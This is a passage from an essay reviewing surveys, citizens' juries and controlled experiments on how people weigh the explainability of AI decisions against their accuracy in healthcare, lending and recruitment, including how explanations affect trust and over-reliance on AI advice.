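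The exchange rate is easier to compare between studies. Careless answers make choices look more random, which shrinks both weights. If both halved, to 0.04 and 0.2, an explanation would still be worth 5 points, but the share choosing the explained system at a 10-point loss would rise from 40% to 45%.

The model also treats every percentage point of accuracy alike, although an applicant might accept a drop from 95% to 92% and refuse one from 63% to 60%. And a share of 40% could mean that all applicants are torn, or that 40% of them always want an explanation and the rest never do. A bank could satisfy applicants in the second case by offering both systems, but that wouldn't help applicants who are torn.

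### High stakes raise the demand for explanations and for accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in the US and the UK, which first collected ratings and then had people make choices. In two representative samples, people rated how important it was for an AI system to be understandable across many applications, assuming that it performed accurately. The average ratings were 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK, on a scale where 3 meant "moderately important" and 5 "extremely important". High-stakes applications scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones, and applications that allocate scarce resources scored almost 0.6 points higher than the others.

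Most of the applications that involved scarce resources also had high stakes, so the effects of scarcity and stakes couldn't be separated in these ratings. Nussberger and colleagues then gave 84 people four versions of the same decisions, such as who gets a vaccine, varying stakes and scarcity independently. High stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. Another 261 people rated models that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. They wanted explanations at every level of accuracy, and only slightly less when the model was more accurate.

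However, participants leaned modestly towards accuracy when they had to trade it off against explainability. In study 3B, 112 participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". Zero was neutral and negative numbers favoured accuracy. The average was −0.36. In study 3C, a representative US sample of 1,344 answered the same question, and the average was −0.32. Both averages are clearly below zero, but the published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4. The average answer was therefore only about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral, and many participants probably leaned towards explanation.

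High stakes and scarcity had made explanations seem more important, but they now pushed people towards accuracy. In study 3B, high stakes moved the average answer a further 0.42 towards accuracy, and scarcity moved it 0.30. These participants had seen all four versions of each decision, which may have drawn their attention to the differences. In study 3C, where each person saw only one combination, the shifts fell to 0.28 and 0.15, and Nussberger and colleagues call the effects extremely small. The evidence that people generally favour accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that high stakes make them favour it more.

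The ratings and the slider results are compatible. Suppose the invented weights of 0.08 for a point of accuracy and 0.4 for an explanation hold for a store card, and rise to 0.20 and 0.8 for a mortgage. The weight on an explanation doubles, which would show up in a rating survey. But the weight on accuracy rises two and a half times, so an explanation is worth 4 points of accuracy instead of 5. A mortgage applicant has more to lose from both an unexplained refusal and a wrong one.

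### A choice between systems at least as good as a doctor

A Danish choice experiment on hospital care had a very different result. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 adults to choose twelve times between three AI systems, with the option of rejecting all three. The systems differed in six features, whose shares of the total weight were as follows:

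| Feature | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the physician or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How explainable the decision is | 27.3% |
| Whether someone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How well the system performs | 6.6% |
| Whether it suggests diagnoses or treatments | 3.0% |
| How severe the diseases are | 1.5% |

Explanation had about four times the weight of performance. Using the published weights, a system that is as explainable as a physician and performs equally well has a value of 1.106 − 0.319 = 0.787. A system that performs significantly better than a physician but offers no explanation has a value of 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569. If the systems are otherwise alike, the logit formula implies that a person with these average weights would choose the explainable one about 80% of the time.

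The respondents probably didn't have a detailed technical account in mind. The highest level of explainability they could choose was that of a physician's decision, and physicians often give only a sentence or two. Ploug and colleagues accept that their results reveal little about the kind of explanation people want. Responsibility mattered most to these respondents, so a hospital that perfected its explanations but let the system make the final decision would be ignoring their main concern.

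Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the Danish questionnaire for Singapore, where 596 people completed it. Responsibility again came first, with 31.5%, followed by explainability with 27.7%, and the quality of the system's suggestions had about 9%. The preference for explanation over performance is therefore not unique to Denmark. But both teams offered only systems that were as good as a doctor, somewhat better or much better, so the results don't show whether people would still choose explanation if it meant accepting a system worse than their doctor.

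### More results that seem to conflict

The largest survey seems to support the Danish result. For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. When asked to choose, 70.2% of the 12,563 who answered preferred an explainable system to a more accurate one whose decisions they couldn't follow. Most patients also wanted AI and physicians to make diagnoses together, with physicians making the final decision.

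A recent US experiment seems to support the opposite view. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to imagine they had a rash and to make six choices between pairs of clinic visits in which an AI system would diagnose it. An AI that performed better than a specialist raised the probability of choosing a visit by 32.5 percentage points compared with one that performed worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence raised it by 18.4 points, and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration raised it by 11.1.

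Performance had the largest effect of the six features, but explanation was not one of them. People cared a lot about performance when they compared it with clinicians, regulators and training data, but they might have cared even more about explanations, or hardly at all.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest summary of the evidence, has the same problem. It reviewed 28 choice experiments from 27 studies, covering 30 applications. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 applications, but fewer than half of the experiments included explainability. Explainability was the most important feature in a South African experiment that didn't include effectiveness, and the least important in a Chinese experiment that did. The review is good evidence that people want medical AI to work, but much weaker evidence of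 how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

| Study | Who answered | How the researchers described accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nussberger and colleagues, study 3C | 1,344 US adults | From "not at all" to "completely" accurate | A modest lean towards accuracy over explanation |
| Ploug and colleagues | 1,027 Danish adults | From as good as a physician to significantly better | Explanation well ahead of performance |
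| Toh and colleagues | 596 people in Singapore | From as good as a doctor to much better | Explanation well ahead of performance |
| Busch and colleagues | 12,563 hospital patients | "High" or "higher" | 70.2% chose the explainable system |
| Bracic and colleagues | 3,000 US adults | From worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist | Performance first, but explanation not included |

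### The size of the accuracy loss

In a choice experiment, each feature's share of the total weight depends on the levels that the researchers offer. Researchers calculate the share by dividing the difference in value between the feature's best and worst levels by the sum of these differences for all features. With the invented weights from the loan example, having an explanation always makes a difference of 0.4. If the systems' accuracy ranges only from 90% to 92%, accuracy makes a difference of 0.16, and explanation's share is 0.4 / 0.56, or 71%. If accuracy ranges from 70% to 95%, it makes a difference of 2.0, and explanation's share falls to 17%, even though the applicants' preferences are the same.

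Zhang, Liu and colleagues point to a real case in which diagnostic accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% but waiting time only from 0 to 30 minutes. Accuracy was bound to look more important than it would have over a narrower range. Ploug and colleagues likewise think that performance would have carried more weight if they had included systems that did worse than physicians. They left such systems out because they didn't expect hospitals to adopt them.

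The figures from Bracic and colleagues show how much this can matter. Respondents were 19.1 percentage points more likely to choose a visit when the AI was as good as a general practitioner than when it was worse. Making the AI better than a specialist added another 13.4 points. Without the worst level, performance would have had a smaller effect than the presence of a clinician, which added 18.4 points. The American results would then have resembled the Danish ones, where the physician's role mattered more than performance. Respondents in both countries may have wanted a system at least as good as a doctor and cared less about improvements beyond that.

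The slider used by Nussberger and colleagues covered the widest range of all, since one end stood for an AI that was not accurate at all. Few people would want a useless diagnosis, even with an excellent explanation, so we would expect the average answer to favor accuracy. That average doesn't show that people would refuse to give up 2 or 3 points of accuracy. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (2025) reports an experiment on lending, insurance and healthcare in which people weighed accuracy against fairness rather than explanation. In all three areas, the size of the accuracy loss was one of the two features that most affected their choices.

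The range of levels affects the measured weights because of how the weights are calculated, but the idea that it explains the whole difference between the Danish and American results is conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to repeat the Danish experiment and add systems that perform worse than a physician.

### The wording of the question

Patients in the survey by Busch and colleagues chose between "a high degree of accuracy" with a clearly comprehensible decision path and "a higher accuracy" with an incomprehensible one. The paper describes the 70.2% who chose the first option as preferring explainable AI even with a slight loss of accuracy, but the patients never saw the word "slight" or any numbers. One patient could reasonably have imagined a choice between 97% and 98%, while another might have imagined 85% and 95%. Because both options sounded accurate, it was easy to choose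 the explainable one.

The question also left unclear whether only the patient would be unable to follow the system's reasoning, or whether nobody could, including her doctor. Patients who imagined that their doctor couldn't follow it may have chosen the explainable system to keep the doctor in control, which would fit their other answers. This is a guess, because nobody asked them how they had understood the question.

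In earlier US research that Busch and colleagues cite, only 42% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable with a very accurate AI diagnosis that came without an explanation. This seems to show much less demand for explanations, but both percentages could be true of the same people, because a patient can be comfortable with an unexplained diagnosis and still choose an explained one when both are available.

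Definitions can also affect answers. Nussberger and colleagues told participants that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, and they acknowledge that the word "mistakes" may have inflated the value of accuracy. Hardly anyone wants mistakes, whereas "not explainable" sounds like a technical limitation. Ploug and colleagues told respondents that AI systems are quite good at diagnosis, but that they sometimes make errors or treat patients unjustly, and that their suggestions can be difficult to explain. These statements were true, but they may have drawn attention to explanation and discrimination. Ploug and colleagues consider the risk of bias low, but acknowledge that there is no standard for judging whether a description is neutral.

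There is some direct evidence that presentation matters. When Nussberger and colleagues ran an additional experiment without mentioning that stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect of scarcity on the trade-off was no longer statistically significant. But using "understandable" instead of "explainable" made no obvious difference to their participants' ratings. Wording could plausibly explain why the Danish survey, the patient survey and the slider studies disagree, but this remains a conjecture because the studies also differed in many other ways.

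A good survey question about loans would state how many errors the system makes and whom they affect. "Three points less accurate" could mean that, in every hundred applicants, the bank wrongly refuses three more creditworthy people or lends to three more who will default. An applicant has much more personal reason to worry about the first kind of error. If the question doesn't specify which kind it means, researchers can't tell whether an applicant who accepts lower accuracy is accepting a greater risk of being wrongly refused or a greater risk that the bank will lose money.

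### Who answers

There is only weak evidence that patients, whose own health is at stake, value explanations more than healthy people do. Busch and colleagues found that patients in poor health were more sceptical about AI in general, but the preference for explainable systems was similar across most groups. In the Danish survey, people who had recently been in hospital or had a chronic illness gave explanation about the same weight as everyone else.

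Region may matter more. In Asia, 62.8% of patients chose the explainable system, compared with about 80% in North and South America. These differences could reflect culture, but the patients also answered in 26 languages, and the hospitals recruited whoever was available and willing. A convenience sample like this can't establish what patients in a country think, however large it is. The Danish and US samples came closer to their national populations, but they were also drawn from people who had agreed to join online panels.

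People who use a system may want something different from those whom it affects. Ploug and colleagues mention a study of industry experts choosing an AI system for maintaining aircraft turbines, in which performance had 61% of the weight and explainability 20%. In the experiments that Zhang, Liu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians put additional emphasis on response time and how they interacted with the system, while patients and the public cared more about cost. We can't infer the preferences of loan officers or applicants from studies of doctors and patients, but by analogy, loan officers might prefer a fast system that fits their work, and applicants might care more about what it costs them.

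*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment on medical, financial and educational applications with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. The features were 11 principles common in ethical guidelines for AI. Overall, people favoured privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency, and gave low priority to sustainability and solidarity. Preferences varied considerably between countries and applications.

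These results don't directly show that people want explanations. The guidelines' principle of transparency also covers disclosure and communication, so a person could favour it because she wants to know whether a bank uses AI. The 11 principles also didn't include accuracy. Privacy's high rank may depend on how abstract the choice was. Privacy was the least important feature in 8 of the 30 medical applications that Zhang, Liu and colleagues examined. People may care about privacy as a principle but give it up for a better diagnosis, though the two sets of studies differ too much to establish this.

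Carroll and colleagues also used *latent class analysis*, which assumes that participants belong to several groups with different weights, and estimates each group's size and weights. They found four groups. The largest, with 47% of participants, showed no specific preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call these people "ethically disengaged" and suggest that they leave such matters to regulators.

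The data don't fully support the label. Someone who doesn't care about ethics could produce a flat pattern of choices, but so could someone who values fairness, privacy and dignity equally. Some respondents may not have known what "solidarity" would mean in a banking app, or may have rushed through the questions. The group's preference for responsibility suggests that at least some of them were paying attention. They may have wanted somebody to answer for the decision and had no view about the other values.

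The size of this group is also a reason to be careful with averages. Suppose 47 of 100 applicants are indifferent to explanations and choose between two equally accurate systems at random, while 40 firmly prefer the system with explanations and 13 firmly prefer the one without. About 64% will then choose the system with explanations, which could be misread as a moderate preference shared by most applicants. Some of the 47 might form a view if they learned how lending models make mistakes and had time to discuss it, as members of citizens' juries do.

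## What people want after deliberation and joint design work

### Why a considered judgment may count for more

People who answer a survey about AI may be thinking about the subject for the first time, and nobody asks them to defend their answers. In a *citizens' jury*, a method Ned Crosby devised in 1971, the organisers choose a small group that resembles the wider population and pay its members for several days of their time. The jurors question experts and discuss a policy problem with one another before giving their answer.

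The rationale comes from the theory of deliberative democracy, which Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*. According to this theory, policy should follow the public's informed and considered opinions. A jury's recommendation is supposed to represent what the wider public would recommend if everyone had the same chance to learn about and discuss the issue. This is close to an informed preference, except that jurors also hear objections from people whose lives differ from their own. Juries also have a political justification, since people deserve a say in the rules that govern them.

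Both reasons depend on how the jury is run. Frost and colleagues argue that a jury's result becomes less legitimate the further the process departs from ideals such as an equal chance of selection for everyone, a question that doesn't favour one answer, and facilitators who keep their own views out of the discussion.

### Two juries and four decisions

In February 2019, two British juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned the juries with a health research centre in Manchester. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), surveys and focus groups (short moderated group discussions) seemed less suitable than juries for such a complex subject.

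*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account. From 451 applicants, the organisers selected 18 people for a jury in Manchester and 18 for one in Coventry. They matched the jurors to the population of England by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to the results of a national survey by comfort with automated decisions. Each jury met for five days. During the first two days, one expert explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, another explained the law, a third argued for accuracy and a fourth argued for explanation.

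The jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders to send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting them. In each case they could choose between the same three systems:

- System A was 75% accurate, which was worse than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
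- System B was 85% accurate, about as good as an expert, and people could learn which factors mattered but not how.
- System C was 95% accurate, better than an expert, and gave no explanation.

The jurors voted anonymously and could give up to three reasons. They also rated how important it was for the person concerned to receive an explanation.

| Decision | Chose A (full explanation) | Chose B (partial explanation) | Chose C (no explanation) | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
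|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

For kidney matching, 13 jurors called an explanation important, but only 3 chose a system that provided one. At least 10 jurors therefore valued an explanation but wouldn't give up ten points of accuracy to get it. In the healthcare votes, most jurors preferred the more accurate system to System B, which already matched an expert and gave a partial explanation. This is evidence against the idea, which the surveys left open, that people care little about further accuracy once a system is as good as a doctor.

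### The jurors' reasons

In the stroke case, jurors thought a fast and accurate diagnosis would save lives and an explanation could come later. Some also pointed out that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. In the kidney case, jurors wanted to avoid failed transplants, which harm the recipient and waste an organ that could have helped someone else. Many saw little use in an explanation because patients couldn't change the medical facts behind the decision, but those who chose system B thought some explanation could help patients avoid another stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney. This part of the dispute is empirical, and doctors could help settle it by listing the factors that patients can influence.

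Accuracy seemed less important in recruitment because there isn't necessarily one best person for a job. Jurors wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve, and they wanted employers to be able to find and correct bias. They debated the criminal justice case most passionately. Jurors doubted that a system could judge something as complicated as whether a person is likely to reoffend, and they worried about the long-term effects of a wrong decision. They also thought an explanation would help the police and the offender discuss the decision. But some preferred system C for this case because it would remove individual officers' prejudices.

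On the last day, the jurors considered AI decisions in general. No juror thought that every AI decision needs an explanation, and only one wanted AI decisions explained where people wouldn't normally explain theirs. Most jurors used current human practice as their standard. This is a reasonable starting point, but relying on it assumes that doctors and officials already explain enough. Vredenburgh, who wants people to have a right to explanations from human institutions too, would reject this assumption.

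The juries discussed that AI already helps decide who gets a loan, but they didn't vote on loans. Judging by the jurors' reasons, a loan decision resembles the recruitment case more than the stroke case. A refused applicant usually has time to read an explanation, can change some of the relevant facts, and may suspect discrimination. Jurors might therefore have wanted the applicant to get at least a partial explanation, but this is an inference from analogy.

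### How far the votes can be trusted

The two cities voted similarly on three of the decisions but differed on recruitment. In Manchester, each system got six votes. In Coventry, 14 jurors chose system B, 1 chose A and 3 chose C. Both juries had the same facilitators and heard the same presentations, so the difference must come from the people, their discussions or chance. Jurors also influence one another, so if a persuasive juror in Coventry won several others over to the middle system, their votes aren't independent evidence.

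Even without this problem, 36 people would be a small sample. If they had been chosen at random and had voted without talking to each other, the 20 votes for system B in recruitment would be consistent with support from about 40% to 70% of the public. The range for system C in the stroke case would be about 71% to 94%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain that majority. But most of the jurors had answered an advert on a job website, and people with five free days and an interest in £500 may differ from everyone else in ways that matching by age and education can't correct.

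The organisers invented the accuracy figures, which van der Veer and colleagues say were meant to offer clear and consistent choices, not to reflect how real systems perform. The gaps were large, with system A making five times as many errors as system C. A juror willing to give up nine points of accuracy for a partial explanation would have voted for system C, as would a juror unwilling to give up any. So we can't tell from the votes what either would choose if a readable model were only one or two points less accurate, as can happen in credit scoring.

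The jurors also had to choose one of three fixed packages. They couldn't ask for system C with a doctor checking its results, or for the option van der Veer and colleagues suggest, a simple model running alongside a complex one. The ICO acknowledges that some experts consider the choice between accuracy and explanation a false one. It also acknowledges that the jurors may have trusted the accuracy figures too much because nobody told them how robust the systems were.

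An Australian jury had more freedom in how it could answer. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, asked 30 people under what circumstances, if any, health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The jurors wrote 15 recommendations in their own words, each of which needed support from at least 24 of them. They wanted an independent body to oversee health AI and patients to be able to refuse it. AI systems would have to perform at least as well as current practice, and developers would have to disclose their systems' training data, flaws and limitations. These demands can't be placed on a scale from full explanation to full accuracy, and British jurors might have made similar ones if their question had allowed it.

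Witnesses may also have influenced the British juries. In the healthcare cases, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients. In the other cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the system, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. The difference between the healthcare votes and the others could partly reflect this difference in witnesses. Similar votes in the two cities don't rule this out, because both juries heard the same witnesses.

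The questions may also have led jurors to think mainly of people who benefit from an accurate system. Some jurors compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner only needs to know that he has won. A patient the system passes over has more reason to ask why. Industry representatives who discussed the results with the ICO doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed themselves.

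Finally, the jurors voted on the four cases only after the hearings, so it isn't clear how much the deliberation changed their minds. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 had said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. This suggests that some changed their views on healthcare, but the earlier question was about human involvement, not explanations. It would have been better to ask the same questions before and after the hearings. *Community perspectives on health AI* surveyed participants before and after a five-and-a-half-hour session.

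### Bringing citizens and doctors into the design

While a jury answers a question about policy, people in *participatory design* help to shape a particular system while its developers can still change it. *Enhancing trust and agency* (Ziethmann, Stieler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Augsburg in Germany did this with a system that analyses skin scans for basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, and helps to set the laser that treats it. The team held one focus group of about two hours with 13 citizens. After an introduction to AI, the citizens discussed what would happen if doctors used the device, if trained nurses did, and if people bought it to use at home.

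Several participants didn't mind that the system was a black box, since they couldn't see into their doctor's head either. But they wanted doctors to understand it well enough to explain its recommendations. They also wanted to know what data it was trained on, and to be able to refuse its use without being disadvantaged. Some worried that doctors under time pressure would follow it blindly, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

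The team reports four changes:

- The doctors' training now covers automation bias.
- Heatmaps mark the parts of a scan that influenced the result most.
- Confidence scores indicate how certain the system is.
- The system learns partly by asking doctors to label selected images, so that they remain involved in its development.

The team also discussed adding a warning that the system may work less well on darker skin and using separate models for different skin types, but doesn't report doing either. Participants were sceptical of AI in treatment. Recommending treatment is part of what the system does, but the team hasn't yet decided how to respond to this scepticism.

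It is unclear how much the citizens influenced these changes. Heatmaps and confidence scores are common in medical imaging, so the team might have added them anyway, and no second team worked without a focus group for comparison. The changes also don't always match the requests. A heatmap might help a doctor explain a diagnosis, but it doesn't show what data the system learned from or give patients a way to refuse AI. The clearest link is between the participants' worry about hurried doctors and the new training, which addresses that problem.

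The participants were citizens who responded to posters and flyers, not patients with this cancer, and all of them were white. Ziethmann and colleagues call the study exploratory for reasons like these. It shows that a development team can act on citizens' concerns, but not that doing so helps patients understand more or make better decisions.

An earlier study from Augsburg asked future users about the explanations themselves. In *Towards a framework for interdisciplinary studies in explainable artificial intelligence*, Ziethmann, Stieler and colleagues (2024) showed two focus groups three versions of an AI tool for reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. One group consisted of medical professionals and the other of developers. The first version gave only a diagnosis. The second added a probability and coloured the parts of the recording that supported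 the diagnosis. The third also coloured the parts that counted against it, and added bar charts and five more ECGs with the same diagnosis.

Participants didn't always want more explanation. The medical professionals wanted to know how the tool had reached its diagnosis and what data it was trained on. But in an emergency they wanted to see only what they needed for a quick decision, and they thought the extra material in the third version would be more useful for teaching. The developers found the five additional ECGs somewhat random because they lacked the medical knowledge to see the similarities. These comments suggest a short display for emergencies and a longer one for teaching. The study ends with recommendations and doesn't report a redesigned tool, so it shows that participants influenced ideas about the design, but not that they changed the design itself.

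Bias hardly came up in either of these groups, whereas a participant in the skin cancer study raised the lack of darker skin in the training data. A team that addressed only what its participants mentioned could miss a serious problem because of who happened to take part. Fair treatment is an ethical standard, so developers have to test for bias even if no participant mentions it.

### Information or authority

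A jury's verdict has *authority* if decision-makers have a reason to follow it even when they would have decided differently. It is only *information* if it matters to them just as evidence of what people want and why.

The ICO combined information from the British juries with the results of three discussions with industry. It suggested that the healthcare votes may mean patients want a different kind of explanation, such as evidence that someone has tested the system's safety, rather than none at all. In the resulting guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2023), the ICO tells organisations to select explanations by considering the domain, the use and the impact on the individual. This fits the jurors' view that context matters, but it leaves the selection to the organisation.

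van der Veer and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion. They argue that a rule entitling people to an explanation in all circumstances may not match citizens' preferences or their best interests. The votes are some evidence about preferences. Whether such a rule would harm people's interests depends on how much accuracy explanations really cost, which jurors couldn't discover from invented figures.

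A jury has a better claim to authority if everyone had a chance to serve and a decision-maker has committed to responding to its recommendations. The Australian organisers came closer to giving everyone a chance by inviting 6,000 randomly selected households, although only 109 eligible people replied. But researchers convened that jury, and no health authority had to act on its recommendations. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* describes a jury with a more direct role, in which members, including people living with cancer, decided which form of consent a particular research project should use for patients' data.

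Jurors' votes also differ from ordinary preferences because jurors are asked what an institution should do for everyone. The British jurors considered costs to the health service and the waste of donated kidneys as well as what they would want as patients. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations* also found that jurors considered the health service's capacity and the effects on different social groups. Such votes are partly moral judgments, so it makes sense to examine the reasons for them as well as count them. The fact that doctors don't usually give an explanation is a weak reason not to require one, since the practice may be a bad one. A delay to urgent treatment would be a strong reason, and a hospital can check whether giving an explanation would cause one.

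This kind of reasoning suits questions the public has to settle together, such as how much a health service should spend on making its systems explainable. It is less clear that a jury's vote could override one patient's claim to know why she didn't get a kidney.

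## What explanations do to users in controlled experiments

The British jurors who wanted explanations for recruitment decisions expected the explanations to help rejected applicants improve and help employers find bias. Researchers can test expectations like these by giving explanations to some people and not to others, then comparing what the two groups do.

### How an experiment separates trust from reliance

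In a typical experiment, a participant makes a decision alone, sees an AI system's advice, and then makes a final decision. Some participants also see an explanation of the advice. The researchers deliberately include some wrong advice, because if the advice were always right, an explanation that got people to accept all of it would look like a success.

Cases where the participant initially disagrees with the system are the most informative. For these cases, *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measures two kinds of mistake. *Over-reliance* is the share of wrong recommendations that people switch to, and *under-reliance* is the share of correct recommendations that they don't switch to.

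Suppose a loan officer initially disagrees with a model about 100 applicants, and the model is right about 60 of them. These are invented results for three versions of the system:

| What the officer sees | Switches to correct advice (out of 60) | Switches to wrong advice (out of 40) | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 42 | 22 | 60 |
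| Advice with an informative explanation | 42 | 4 | 78 |

With the persuasive explanation, the officer follows the model 64 times instead of 40. His under-reliance falls from 50% to 30%, but his over-reliance rises from 25% to 55%, and he gets no more cases right. Researchers who asked him only how much he trusted the model would probably have recorded an improvement.

Srinivasan and Thomason tracked both trust and reliance. A simulated AI system advised laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the system's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

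Which of the two kinds of mistake doctors made was associated with how much they trusted the system. This doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes, because trust wasn't assigned at random. Doctors who trusted the system less may also have differed in how confident they were in their own diagnoses.

### A weak link between explainability and trust

The broadest evidence on trust comes from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), which combined the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.19, which means that differences in explainability account for only about 4% (0.19 squared) of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak by the benchmarks they cite.

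The correlation also varies widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences and not chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie between about zero and almost 0.4. Some explanations probably raise trust a lot in some settings and not at all in others, so a bank can't infer much about its own letters from the average correlation.

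A correlation doesn't show that explanations increase trust, because people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more generously. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. The other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how these produced correlations. Most importantly, the average doesn't separate good systems from bad ones, so it doesn't show whether the added trust was warranted.

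### Explanations of right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with language models that did separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had generated the material with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity in 2024.

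The first two columns below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two show how often, based on these percentages, people would be right overall if they behaved the same way with models of different accuracy.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Right overall if the model is right 50% of the time | Right overall if the model is right 90% of the time |
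|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without sources, explanations raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by almost 5 when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between these two increases. Sources worked differently. They raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. (People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

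The best version depends on how often the model errs. Sources alone did best in the experiment, but with a model that is right 90% of the time, explanation and sources together would do better, because people would have few wrong answers to accept. This calculation assumes that people would check a more accurate model just as carefully, which they might not.

When no sources were shown, participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost the same, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7 on average. Asking follow-up questions is one of the simplest ways to discover a mistake, but an explanation cut the share of participants who wanted to ask one about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%.

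Some of the explanations contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions produced such contradictions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

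The benefit of sources also has limits. The links were real and mostly accurate, which a language model's links may not be. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. But people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

These explanations argued for an answer and didn't necessarily describe how the model had reached it. Many people miss this difference. In a preliminary study, nine of 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT took its responses as at least partly an account of how it reached its answers. A refused applicant could easily read a letter written by a language model the same way.

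Earlier research had found that explanations can raise trust even when they are meaningless. Researchers call these *placebic* explanations, after the placebo in medicine. For example, a bank might tell an applicant, "We refused your application because our assessment did not support approval," which sounds like a reason but gives no information. An experiment that compares an explanation only with no explanation therefore can't show whether people responded to its content. Adding a third group that receives a placebic explanation would help to show this.

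### Choosing when to explain

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether explanations work better if people see them only when their trust is low. One group never saw an explanation, another always saw one supporting the system's advice, and a third saw one only when their latest trust rating was 4 or lower. In the third group, explanations reduced under-reliance when trust was low by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. Always showing explanations helped less and made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

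They also tried the opposite approach with people who trusted the system a lot. When a rating was above 8, the system gave reasons why its own advice might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23%.

Part of the benefit may come from having time to think. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could decide. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. For people with low trust, the researchers tried a message that the AI was "thinking", which didn't help. But that delay came before the advice appeared, so it gave them no extra time to consider it. (The message was also untrue, since the system did no additional reasoning.)

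A bank would find this method hard to copy. It requires an estimate of how much the loan officer trusts the system, and the researchers could not infer trust accurately from participants' behaviour, so they had to keep asking them. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, whereas a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

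### Explanations that people rate highly

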